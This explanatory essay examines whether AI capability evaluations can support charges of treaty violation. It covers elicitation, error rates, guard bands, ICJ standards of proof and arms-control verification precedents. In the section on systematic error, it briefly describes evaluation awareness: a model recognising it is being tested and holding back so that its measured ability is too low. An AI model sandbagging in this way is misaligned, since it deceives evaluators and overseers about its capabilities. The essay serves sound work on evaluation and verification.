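# AI Evaluations as Evidence of Treaty Violations: Standards of Proof, Error Rates and Disputes

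## What an AI evaluation produces and what a charge of violation needs

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI model's capabilities or behaviour that yields a score or a graded judgment. Companies run evaluations before releasing a model, and government institutes run them to advise ministers. A typical one might measure whether a model can find flaws in software or give a novice real help with a dangerous pathogen.

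International agreements on AI are at a much earlier stage. Researchers have drafted treaties that would restrict the most powerful models, and diplomats have begun to discuss some related subjects. Under any agreement that sets limits, states need a way to tell whether another state has broken them. Whether test scores are a good way to do this depends on what a test produces and what an accusation between states requires.

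### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a treaty forbids any model that can break into a defended computer network without human help, and an agency has one model to test against that rule. The steps in this example are ordinary.

The agency starts by writing down what it wants to know. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a February 2026 post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that government testers from nine countries and the European Union agree that evaluators should specify their purpose before they develop or run an evaluation. The purpose determines whether testers estimate the best a model can do or how it performs in everyday use, a distinction that readers of scores easily overlook. The two numbers may be far apart. A ban on what a model *can* do calls for the best-case figure.

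The agency then builds 100 practice networks as tasks, each with a hidden file that the model can reach only by breaking in. Whether these fairly represent the defended networks that the treaty's drafters had in mind is a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what people say it measures.

Elicitation is the effort (prompts, tools, extra training, repeated attempts) a tester puts into bringing out what a model can do. Repeated attempts alone can raise the same model's score a lot. If the model has a 20 percent chance of getting into any given network on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-0.2)^k$. The agency should expect a score of about 20 out of 100 with one attempt per network, 36 with two, and 67 with five.

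Grading is easy here, since the model either retrieves the file or does not. For a task like "write a workable plan", a human expert or a second AI model has to judge the answer against a marking scheme, and the judge makes mistakes. As the government testers recommend, the agency also reads the transcripts, which record each attempt step by step. The model may have failed on one network because the test software crashed, or succeeded on another because someone left the file unprotected.

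Suppose the agency allows five attempts and the model gets into 67 of 100 networks. Another 100 similar networks would give a slightly different count because of random error, which differs from one measurement to the next and shrinks with repetition. For a score of $p$ on $n$ tasks, the usual size of this error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is just under 5 percentage points here. The 95 percent interval therefore runs from roughly 58 to 76 percent. With 10,000 tasks, the interval would narrow to about one point either way.

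Systematic error, or bias, pushes every measurement in the same direction, so repeating the test doesn't reduce it. One source is weak elicitation, which means failing to draw out a model's full ability. Another is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. If a model holds back on all 10,000 tasks, the agency will get a precise estimate of its ability that is too low.

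The last step is interpretation. Suppose the treaty sets the limit at 60. The agency needs a decision rule, fixed in advance, for which results count as exceeding it. If any score above 60 counts, this model's score of 67 exceeds the limit. The agency might instead have set a guard band, a margin between the legal limit and the score at which it declares a violation, to allow for measurement error. With a guard band of 10 points, it would declare a violation only at 70 or above, and the model would pass. Guard bands reduce false positives (results that indicate a violation where there is none) but increase false negatives (results that miss a real violation). They therefore lower the detection probability, which is the chance of catching a real violation of a stated size.

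So an outsider can learn very little from "67" without knowing the task set, the number of attempts, the interval and the decision rule.

### From a finding to an accusation

A finding is a technical body's statement of what its tests showed, before anyone draws a legal conclusion. An example is "Under protocol P, model M gained access to 67 of 100 test networks, with a 95 percent interval of 58 to 76."

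To reach a legal conclusion, somebody has to apply the treaty's words to the finding and to many facts that no test supplies. Did a developer under the accused state's jurisdiction build model M, and did it do so after the treaty took effect? Does the treaty make a state answerable for a private company? Does "able to" in the relevant article mean able within five attempts, or one? Engineers can help with part of this, for example through attestation, which is technical proof that a named model was run on a named test and produced the recorded output. Most of the rest is lawyers' work and depends on the standard of proof (how sure the decision-maker must be to find a violation) and the burden of proof (which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive).

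A noncompliance charge is a formal accusation by a state or treaty body that a party has broken its obligations. Making one is a political act. A government may be convinced that a rival has cheated but say nothing, because it wants another negotiation to succeed or because disclosing the evidence would expose an intelligence source. It may also make an accusation on weak evidence because doing so is useful.

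People often run these steps together, as in the headline "Tests show that state A broke the treaty", and mistakes at one step then become hard to see at the next. A finding may be accurate even though no violation occurred, because the model predates the treaty. A finding may also be too weak to show a violation that did occur. The 58-to-76 interval matters to whoever has to draw the legal conclusion, but a press statement is likely to leave it out.

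### Rules that an evaluation could help to enforce

How much a test result can do for an accuser depends on what the treaty asks of its parties.

The simplest case is a capability limit, a treaty rule that forbids building or deploying a model able to do a specified thing to a specified degree. A state violates a ban on building when such a model exists on its territory, and a ban on deploying when someone there releases one. An evaluation tests directly for the forbidden capability, but a high score can support a charge far better than a low score can clear a suspect. If a model broke into the test networks unaided, it can break into similar networks, unless the answer had leaked or the grader was faulty. If it failed, a better tester might still have got it to succeed.

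Drafters would also have to say whether the limit applies to models, systems or both. A system that adds tools, memory and other software to a model is often more capable than the model alone. Government testers agree that they should evaluate systems as well as models, but AISI reported in February that they had not settled on the best way to do it.

Under a duty to test before deployment, by contrast, a party promises that developers will run specified tests on certain models before release. It breaks the promise if a developer releases one of these models, even a harmless one, without a test that meets the specification. The score hardly matters, because releasing a dangerous model after proper testing is not a violation unless another rule forbids it. Evidence for the charge would mostly be paperwork, such as dates, logs and the protocol. A new evaluation becomes useful when the accused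 state can show a test but the accuser thinks it was a sham. If an outside tester gets three times the score with routine effort, the original tester probably did not try very hard.

A state violates a duty to report test results truthfully by filing a false report or withholding one. The obvious check is to run the test again and compare the results, but the comparison is easy to get wrong. In the example of the invented model, a state's own laboratory allows two attempts per network and reports 36, while the treaty agency allows five and gets 67. The gap is more than four times what random error would usually produce between two such scores, so chance is not a believable explanation. Both reports are truthful, and the scores differ because the laboratories allowed different numbers of attempts. To show dishonesty, the accuser would need to know that both laboratories followed the same protocol,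 or to see the first laboratory's logs. Reproducibility, the agreement between results from different laboratories testing the same model under the same protocol, has to be established before any inference about honesty.

### What states have agreed by December 2026

No binding treaty in force limits what an AI model may be able to do.

The nearest thing to a general AI treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which states negotiated in the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind, but it is not yet binding on anyone. It takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework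 Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a government register, shows 21 signatures and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so three member states still need to ratify. The convention takes effect a little over three months after the fifth ratification, so even if four more parties ratified in December 2026, it could not start before April 2027. The United States signed in 2024 but has not ratified, and China has not signed.

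The Council of Europe's AI convention also has a different subject. Its parties undertake to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and they accept no ceiling on capability. It does come close to a duty to test, and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law Framework Convention* classes it as including testing requirements. But a charge that a party had failed to test would soon meet difficulties, because private companies build most leading models and each party has some choice in how it deals with private actors. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them. The EU will do so through its own AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". An untested model from a private firm might therefore put one party in breach but not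 another. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis that draws on the negotiating documents, finds that the drafters lowered the level of protection as the talks went on.

Negotiations on military AI have moved more slowly. A weeklong UN conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. According to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner, the countries did not commit to the binding rules the UN Secretary-General wanted.

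The United States and China have cooperated on AI more than many people expected, but they have not moved towards limits. Both governments, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), said in September 2026 that they would set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. In November, after the two presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions no written text. Even if a text exists, the promise concerns how armed forces use AI, and a test of what a model can do would give almost no evidence of whether a human was involved in a decision.

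### The government testing network

Government testers already work together across borders through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was renamed in December 2025. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK coordinates it, and China is not a member. Members run joint tests and completed a first guide to best practice in July 2026, but they built the network for research and advice, and it has no power to inspect anyone. National institutes are in a similar position. Australia's is an advisory body with no explicit verification mandate, as the Lowy Institute's September 2026 commentary *AI needs trust* points out, and a separate office handles nuclear and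 chemical verification. The network is also not obviously neutral. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, gives the aims of American participation as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence".

### Tests in a draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft treaty that sets its limits in computing power instead of capability. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of AI much smarter than humans. The draft would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP (the elementary arithmetic operations that a chip performs) and require approval and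 monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Inspectors would check compliance by tracking AI chips and their use. A state would break the rule by allowing too large a training run, whatever the resulting model scored on any test. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty covers evaluations in *Article XIII*, its article on reviews. The treaty's agency may require tests of models trained legally, within the limits, and the results help determine whether the limits need revising. An alarming score would therefore give the agency a reason to tighten the rules for everyone, but it would not put the developer's government in breach. This fits the reasoning behind the limits. Nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous capability requires, and better algorithms and data keep raising what a model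 of a given training size can do, so a limit that looked cautious at signing may not stay cautious.

The procedure also fits that purpose. Agency officials run the tests, at the agency's own facilities or at monitored chip clusters, with methods that the agency chooses and may update. Other governments may hear which tests took place, and the agency may give them a summary of the results, but they get no access to a model they did not train unless its owner agrees. The head of the agency may release more detail if that seems necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. A summary is probably enough for deciding whether to lower a threshold. An accused government would want the tasks, the logs and a chance to rerun the test, but Article XIII gives it no right to any of these.

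How good would an evaluation result have to be, and what procedures would it need, before one state could fairly use it to charge another with breaking an AI agreement?

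## How sure one must be: standards and burdens of proof between states

International law has no single standard of proof for charges between states, so courts, inspectorates and foreign ministries choose their own wording. Courts in English-speaking countries, by contrast, have set standards, for example "beyond reasonable doubt" for crimes and "the balance of probabilities", meaning more likely than not, for most lawsuits. The drafters of an AI treaty could write in any standard they liked. If they left it out, whoever judged a charge would probably borrow from existing practice.

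### The World Court asks for more as the charge gets worse

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, has the longest record to borrow from. Bills's doctoral thesis, *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ* (2025), finds that the judges state and apply the standard inconsistently and give little justification for it. In boundary disputes they ask for "sufficient" evidence and tend to choose the most plausible claim. In cases about the use of force they have asked for "convincing" or "conclusive" evidence, and in genocide cases for "fully conclusive" evidence. Lawyers disagree about how many standards these phrases represent. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) raises the possibility that several of them are different wordings of the same three standards.

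The principle that graver accusations require greater certainty goes back to the Corfu Channel judgment of 1949. British sailors had died when their warships struck mines in Albanian waters. Britain alleged that Albania had laid the mines or, failing that, had connived with another state that did, but it proved neither. The judges said that an accusation of "such exceptional gravity" required more certainty than Britain's evidence could give. They still found the evidence strong enough to hold Albania responsible for a lesser wrong, failing to warn passing ships. Naval experts had established that the mines were recent, and Albania watched the channel so closely that the judges were sure it must have known about them.

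In the Oil Platforms case, decided by the International Court of Justice in 2003, the United States pleaded self-defence for destroying Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf, partly on the ground that Iran had laid a mine that damaged an American frigate. Searchers had found other mines nearby with serial numbers that matched Iranian ones. The Court called the evidence "highly suggestive" but not "conclusive", and the plea failed. The serial numbers linked the nearby mines to Iran but did not establish who had laid the one that hit the frigate. An AI evaluation can fall short in the same way if it establishes beyond serious argument that a model has a forbidden capability but not which government is responsible for it.

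In the Bosnian Genocide case, Bosnia argued that the balance of probabilities was enough because it was alleging a breach of a treaty. Serbia argued that so grave a charge required proof that left no room for reasonable doubt. The International Court of Justice (2007) set a standard much closer to Serbia's, requiring "fully conclusive" evidence that genocide had occurred and that Serbia was responsible for it. For the separate charge that Serbia had failed to prevent or punish genocide, it required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation". The Court rejected the main charge but found that Serbia had failed both to prevent and to punish genocide.

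Even the highest standard of proof can be met. On 19 November 2026 the Court ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, and AFP's *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026) notes that it was the first time the Court had condemned a state for that crime. Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, reports in EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026) that the Court kept the "fully conclusive" standard, although one judge invited it to depart from it. In his view the standard is in practice the same as "beyond a reasonable doubt". Klamberg's *The Only Reasonable Inference* (2026) points out that the judges all accepted that genocidal intent had to be the only reasonable inference, but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed.

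The Court would probably want something close to "conclusive" evidence before ruling that a government had secretly built a model banned by an AI treaty. There is a decent argument that such a charge would not be grave enough for the Court's strict standard. Bills observes that every case in which the Court applied that standard involved a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that no treaty can override it, such as the ban on genocide. A capability limit would be an ordinary treaty rule. But Bills also explains the Court's strictness by its concern for how a finding would affect the accused state, and this ruling could bring sanctions or worse. An accuser might do better with a narrower charge, that the state failed to stop a company from building the model, since the Bosnian judgment used less strict wording for failures of prevention.

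Weighing the evidence is a bigger problem than setting the standard of proof. The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) spends one paragraph on the standard and 49 on how much weight to give the evidence. The approach set out in the Bosnian judgment would put an accuser's own evaluation at a disadvantage, because the judges treat with caution any material that a party prepared specially for the case or that comes from a single source. They prefer records from the time of the events and pay particular attention to a state's admissions against its own interest. On that approach, a developer's old internal test logs might count for more than a newer and better test by a rival government.

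A court with a high standard of proof also does not readily accept findings made under a lower one. In 2007 the International Court of Justice gave no weight to preliminary rulings of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal. The trial of the Bosnian Serb politician Momčilo Krajišnik shows why. In 2005 the tribunal refused to dismiss a genocide charge against him halfway through the trial, but a year later, after hearing all the evidence, it acquitted him of genocide. Myanmar tried to extend this reasoning. According to Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026), it argued that "no reliance can be placed" on a UN fact-finding mission that had worked to a lower standard than the Court's. The Court treated the mission's findings with some caution but, after examining its methods and finding them rigorous, still regarded the findings as credible. An AI testing body that worked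 to a modest standard could hope for similar treatment if it documented its methods well.

### What compliance bodies commit themselves to

Most accusations of treaty-breaking never reach a court. They appear in reports by governments and inspectorates, which have developed vocabularies of their own.

The US State Department reports regularly on whether other countries keep their arms control commitments. A forerunner of these reports, which President Reagan sent to Congress in January 1984, expressed varying degrees of certainty about Soviet violations. It called some conduct a "violation", but described a radar in Siberia as "almost certainly" a violation, a new missile as a "probable violation", and some underground nuclear tests as a "likely violation".

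A government that writes "violation" commits itself on both the facts and the law, and it looks foolish if it is wrong about either. "Likely violation" commits it only to the view that a breach is more probable than not, and readers cannot tell whether the doubt concerns what the other state did or what the treaty means. The term "concerns", which the State Department used in 2020 about activity at China's nuclear test site, is weaker still and commits a government only to the claim that something looks suspicious.

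None of these phrases came with a numerical probability. By contrast, the common guidance for US intelligence agencies defines "likely" as 55 to 80 percent and "almost certain" as 95 to 99 percent. A treaty could easily adopt a similar scale, though governments may prefer the vagueness.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which polices the worldwide ban on them, has a team that identifies who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. The team reports a conclusion when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" it. UN commissions of inquiry commonly use the same standard, which requires reliable and consistent information that would lead a sensible person to believe that an event happened. Under this standard, a body can name a culprit while accepting that a criminal court might acquit. The OPCW team says it has no authority to make final findings of noncompliance.

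A finding at this modest, investigator's standard was still enough for a serious penalty. In 2020 the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. In April 2021 the treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights, which they were free to do because the treaty did not require stronger proof.

Once a report is published, people also tend to forget qualifiers such as "likely". *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) examines the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which collapsed in 2019 after the United States and Russia accused each other of cheating. It concludes that compliance disputes can harden into fixed policy positions once they become public, and advises states to raise concerns early and, where possible, in confidence. The parties to an AI treaty therefore have reason to agree on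 what "likely" means before anyone uses the word publicly.

### Who has to prove it, and the trouble with negatives

At the ICJ, the party that asserts a fact has to prove it. In Oil Platforms, Iran brought the case, but the United States had to prove the attacks on which it based its claim of self-defence, and it lost that point because the evidence was inconclusive. In the Myanmar case, the accused state had no legal duty to supply an innocent explanation for its conduct, as an analysis published by Just Security accepts. If the same rule applied to an AI evaluation, the accuser would have to rule out a leaked answer key or a faulty grader. The accused state could stay silent, although that is risky when the evidence is strong.

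Placing the burden on the accuser makes particular sense here because it is so hard for a government to prove that it has no forbidden model. Even if it handed over every model it knew of and testers found nothing in all 50, they would still know nothing about a fifty-first. A trained model is a computer file that its owner can copy, store almost anywhere and run on chips that look like any others. Harack, Trager and colleagues list the "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the main difficulties of checking any AI agreement in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

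A state cannot show that no forbidden model exists, but it might be able to account for what its AI chips have been doing. Harack and colleagues think that, with a serious effort, states could verify rules on data centres within a few years by installing special hardware in the centres and building a jointly trusted facility to process the sensitive records. If every known chip spent its time on permitted work, there was little capacity left for a secret training run. This approach can miss undeclared chips and any model trained before the accounting began, but it gives an honest state a more useful way to support its claim of compliance than presenting low test scores.

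Nuclear inspection agreements address the same problem through their wording. Under the standard agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), its governing board can report a state when inspectors cannot confirm that all its nuclear material has stayed out of weapons, without having to prove that anyone made a bomb. In April 1993, after North Korea refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste sites, the board found the country in noncompliance and referred the matter to the UN Security Council. An AI treaty could include similar wording for cases in which testers cannot get access to a model.

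#### Should a refusal count as evidence?

If the accuser carries the burden of proof and the accused state holds all the evidence, the accused can win by refusing access. Many people therefore feel that a refusal should count against the state that makes it.

In Corfu Channel, the ICJ allowed a state in Britain's position "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", because Albania controlled the territory where the evidence was. But it did not shift the burden of proof to Albania, and it required that the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, Serbia produced minutes of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out, citing national security. Bosnia asked the Court to order the full text and, on some points, to reverse the burden of proof. The Court declined, noting that Bosnia already had a great deal of other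 evidence. It added, ambiguously, that it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that it might draw its own conclusions. The Court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented, partly because he thought the missing passages might well have shed light on Serbia's intent. Before the Myanmar judgment, a post on Opinio Juris proposed that inferences from obstruction should count as one strand of proof among several.

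The case against is that honest states have secrets too. Drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach designers of AI agreements, that access that reassures a rival can also expose weaknesses the rival could exploit later. A data centre may be running commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes on the same chips, and an inspector who checks one may learn about the others.

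Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US and British governments treated gaps in Iraq's accounts of its old weapons as signs of hidden stocks. The US-led Iraq Survey Group later found no stockpiles. Its 2004 report suggested that Saddam Hussein had deliberately left some doubt about whether he had such weapons, partly to deter Iran.

Both sides have a point, and a small calculation helps to separate them. Suppose investigators think there is an even chance that a state is hiding a model, and the state then refuses an inspection. If 90 percent of cheats would refuse, but 60 percent of honest states would too because the inspectors would see military secrets, the refusal raises the chance of cheating only to

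$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.6} = 60 \text{ percent.}$$

If the treaty instead offered an inspection so well shielded that only 10 percent of honest states would refuse it, the same refusal would raise the chance of a violation to 90 percent. How much a refusal should count therefore depends on what the state refused. Daley calls the relevant property "filterability", meaning that inspectors can learn whether a state is complying without learning the secrets around it, and that the state can check for itself that those secrets stay protected. He says it is still conjecture whether anyone can achieve this against a hostile government. Until somebody does, a refusal to open a military data centre is fairly weak evidence of a violation.

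A treaty can avoid some of this difficulty by requiring states to grant access. Refusing access then breaks the treaty, and the accuser can prove the refusal with a dated letter. But the accuser would still have to infer that the state has a forbidden model.

### How much assurance is enough?

Governments also have to decide, before any accusation, whether they can accept the doubt that every verification system leaves. Arms controllers call a system "adequate" when that doubt is acceptable. Daley's essay adopts the claim that adequacy is a political settlement from Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist who has written a history of the politics of nuclear verification. Technical facts, such as the limits of instruments and measurable false-alarm rates, rule out some positions, and politicians decide how much risk to accept within the range that remains.

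Daley gives the example of the attempt in early 1963 to ban all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Soviet Union and the United States negotiated over visits to suspicious sites. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, neither figure came from a technical expert. The talks on a full ban failed, and the treaty that followed left underground tests legal.

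Opponents of an agreement can exploit this kind of doubt. A state might, for example, muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its effectiveness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, engineering and the chance of discovery. Critics of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to cheating, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be. Daley expects the same dispute over AI, with some objections identifying real defects and others serving as technical pretexts for blocking an agreement.

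His own example is a limit on training runs, which he prefers partly because a big run is a visible industrial event. A capability limit would leave even more to argue about, since each side could dispute how hard the testers tried and whether they used the right tasks.

One reply is that agreeing on error rates can make such disputes much less political. The haggling over three or seven visits shows how this might work. Suppose 20 events a year look suspicious, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three visits would have a 15 percent chance of catching the test, and seven would have a 35 percent chance. If five of the 20 events were secret tests, the chance of catching at least one would rise to about 60 percent with three visits and 92 percent with seven. These inputs are invented, but negotiators who had agreed on real ones could have argued about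 whether a 60 percent risk of exposure would deter Moscow. That question is still political, but it is much more useful than asking whether seven is a reasonable number.

Daley accepts a version of this reply. He wants joint exercises before treaty positions harden, with threat models agreed in advance, independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent. It spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley doesn't expect joint exercises to end the politics, but he hopes they will make it harder to invent a new technical objection each time agreement comes close.

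The reply seems right, but it may apply less well to AI than to seismology. Rock behaves the same way from one decade to the next, so an error rate stays useful once scientists have established it. A testing body that measured its error rate on last year's models would have to show that the figure still held for this year's. Daley asks for short, revisable cycles of testing for much the same reason.

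### A test body that is 80 percent sure

Suppose a treaty body has tested a model and is 80 percent sure that the model exceeds the legal limit. That figure depends on the error rates of the tests and on how common violations are, but assume it is sound. What could the body say?

| Standard or phrase | Can the body use it at 80 percent? |
|---|---|
| "Raises concerns" | Yes, though it undersells what the body believes |
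| "Reasonable grounds to believe" | Yes, if the figure comes from reliable and consistent evidence |
| "More likely than not" | Yes, with room to spare |
| "Likely", on the US intelligence scale | Yes, at the very top of the band |
| "Clear and convincing" | Arguable |
| "Beyond reasonable doubt" or "fully conclusive" | No, because a one-in-five chance of error is a reasonable doubt |

The arguable case has no official answer, because courts rarely put numbers on their standards. When the legal scholar C. M. A. McCauliff surveyed US federal judges for an article published in 1982, their answers averaged about 75 percent for "clear and convincing" evidence and about 90 percent for "beyond a reasonable doubt". On those averages the body would just meet the "clear and convincing" standard, though a different panel of judges could easily disagree.

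Showing that a state broke the treaty takes more than showing that a model exceeds the limit. Suppose the body is 80 percent sure that the model exceeds the limit, 90 percent sure that a developer under the state's jurisdiction built it, and 90 percent sure that the developer did so after the treaty took effect. If these doubts are independent, the chance that all three are true is $0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.9$, or about 65 percent. The body could still say that a violation was likely, but it could no longer say that the evidence for one was clear and convincing, even though each piece seemed strong on its own. This is a good reason for a technical body to report on the model and let others decide whether the state violated the treaty.

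The body should also say where its doubt comes from. If the remaining 20 percent is mostly random variation in the results, the body can run more tests and give a firmer answer. If the experts disagree about whether the test networks resemble those the treaty's drafters had in mind, more tests won't help. The word "likely" covers both situations, so the accused state can't learn from it how to respond.

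Whether 80 percent *ought* to be enough for a charge depends on which mistake is worse. Let $C_F$ be the harm from a false accusation and $C_M$ the harm from letting a real violation pass. If the probability of a violation is $p$, accusing does less expected harm than staying silent when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

When a state is 80 percent sure of a violation, a charge makes sense if a false accusation is less than four times as bad as a missed violation. Insisting on 90 percent certainty implies that a false accusation is nine times as bad, and insisting on 99 percent implies that it is 99 times as bad. Criminal courts accept ratios like these because wrongful punishment is terrible and one more guilty person at large is usually bearable, though one more dangerous AI model at large might not be. However, a false charge between nuclear powers could wreck the treaty.

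Governments will not agree on these harms during a dispute, when the accuser has reason to exaggerate $C_M$ and the accused to exaggerate $C_F$. They have a better chance while drafting the treaty, because none of them yet knows whether it will be the accuser or the accused.

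## False accusations and missed violations: the arithmetic

The 80 percent in the last example depended on the test's error rates and on how common violations are. The agency can use probability theory to calculate the error rates once it has fixed the number of tasks and the decision rule. Nobody can calculate how common violations are, and rivals will disagree about it.

### One test of one model

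Suppose a treaty forbids any model that can solve more than 50 percent of a certain kind of task, and the agency tests each model on 100 such tasks. A model's true rate is the share it would solve from an unlimited supply of these tasks. The agency can't observe this rate directly and has only the model's score on the 100 tasks.

If the tasks are independent and the model solves each with probability $p$, one particular pattern of $k$ successes and $100-k$ failures has probability $p^k(1-p)^{100-k}$. Many patterns give the same score, and $\binom{100}{k}$ counts them. The chance of scoring at least $c$ is therefore

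$$P(\text{score} \ge c)=\sum_{k=c}^{100}\binom{100}{k}p^k(1-p)^{100-k}.$$

A model with a true rate of 45 percent complies with the treaty, but its scores scatter around 45 with a standard deviation (the usual size of the random error) of about 5 points. By the formula, an agency that declared a violation at any score above 50 would wrongly flag about 13 percent of such models. It would also flag 46 percent of models whose true rate is exactly 50, even though they comply too.

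The agency can demand a higher score before it declares a violation. To keep false positives at 5 percent or less even for a model exactly at the limit, it has to require a score of at least 59, because a threshold of 58 would produce nearly 7 percent. But a model with a true rate of 60 percent, well over the limit, scores below 59 about 38 percent of the time.

| Score at which the agency declares a violation | Flags a model at 45% | Flags a model at 50% | Misses a model at 60% |
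|---|---|---|---|
| 51 or more | 13% | 46% | 3% |
| 55 or more | 3% | 18% | 13% |
| 59 or more | 0.3% | 4% | 38% |
| 63 or more | under 0.1% | 0.6% | 69% |
| 66 or more | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 87% |

Every step down the table protects compliant states and helps cheats. No choice of rule gets round this with only 100 tasks.

### How many tasks are enough?

Using more tasks reduces missed violations without increasing false accusations. With 400 independent tasks, the standard deviation falls from 5 percentage points to 2.5. A threshold of 217 correct answers then keeps false positives at 5 percent. That is about 4 points above the limit instead of 9, and the chance of missing the 60 percent model drops below 1 percent.

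The number of tasks needed depends mostly on the gap between the limit, $p_0$, and the smallest violation that the treaty wants to catch, $p_1$. For error rates of 5 percent on both sides it is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+1.645\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2,$$

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations above its average that a bell curve exceeds 5 percent of the time. Catching a model at 60 percent takes about 265 tasks. Catching one at 55 percent takes about 1,080, because halving the gap quadruples the work, and catching one at 51 percent takes about 27,000. If every task is a hand-built computer network with a hidden file in it, 27,000 is out of the question. So drafters who write "more than 50 percent" and stop there have left out a number. They also have to say how far over the limit a model must be before they insist on catching it.

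Running the same 100 tasks many times is cheaper than using new ones, and it measures very precisely how the model does on those tasks. But it doesn't show whether they happened to be easier for this model than another 100 would have been. Repetition is enough if the treaty limits performance on a published list of tasks, but the agency needs new tasks if the list is supposed to represent a wider ability.

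### Related tasks count for less

The calculations so far assume that tasks are independent, but the tasks in a test suite rarely are. Good tasks take a long time to write, so testers often write one and then vary it. Because the versions share the same trick, a model that solves one will probably solve the others.

Suppose the 100 tasks are 20 families of 5, and the correlation between tasks in a family is 0.3. (At 0, success on one task tells nothing about its siblings. At 1, the whole family stands or falls together.) For families of size $m$ and correlation $\rho$, the number of independent tasks that would give the same precision is

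$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}=\frac{100}{1+4\times 0.3}\approx 45.$$

The standard deviation is then about 7.4 points instead of 5. An agency that kept its rule of 59 would think it was wrongly flagging 4 percent of models at the limit, when the real figure was about 13 percent. To get back under 5 percent, it would have to raise the threshold to 63, and it would then miss a 60 percent model about 63 percent of the time.

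Adding more variants to each family hardly improves precision. If the agency expanded the same 20 families to 20 tasks each, the resulting 400 tasks would be only as informative as about 60 independent ones. No number of variants could raise that figure above $20/0.3$, or about 67. By contrast, 400 tasks made up of 80 families of 5 are equivalent to about 180 independent ones. An agency that reports "400 tasks" without saying how they are grouped into families has therefore not told the accused state how precise the test was. The state would be entitled to ask for that information, and the agency can estimate the correlation from its own results.

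### Guard bands and who carries the risk

The gap between the limit of 50 and the rule of 59 is a guard band. Engineers have used guard bands for decades to decide whether a product meets its specification. *Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM 106, 2012) sets out the theory. A joint committee of eight international organisations wrote the guide, and the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) republished it.

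The simplest rule in the guide puts the cut-off exactly at the limit. It is also called "shared risk" because both sides accept the consequences of errors. The chance of error can reach 50 percent when the measured value is very close to the limit. The other rules move the cut-off to one side. Under "guarded acceptance", a product passes only if it measures well inside the limit, which protects the buyer, while under "guarded rejection" it fails only if it measures clearly outside, which protects the maker.

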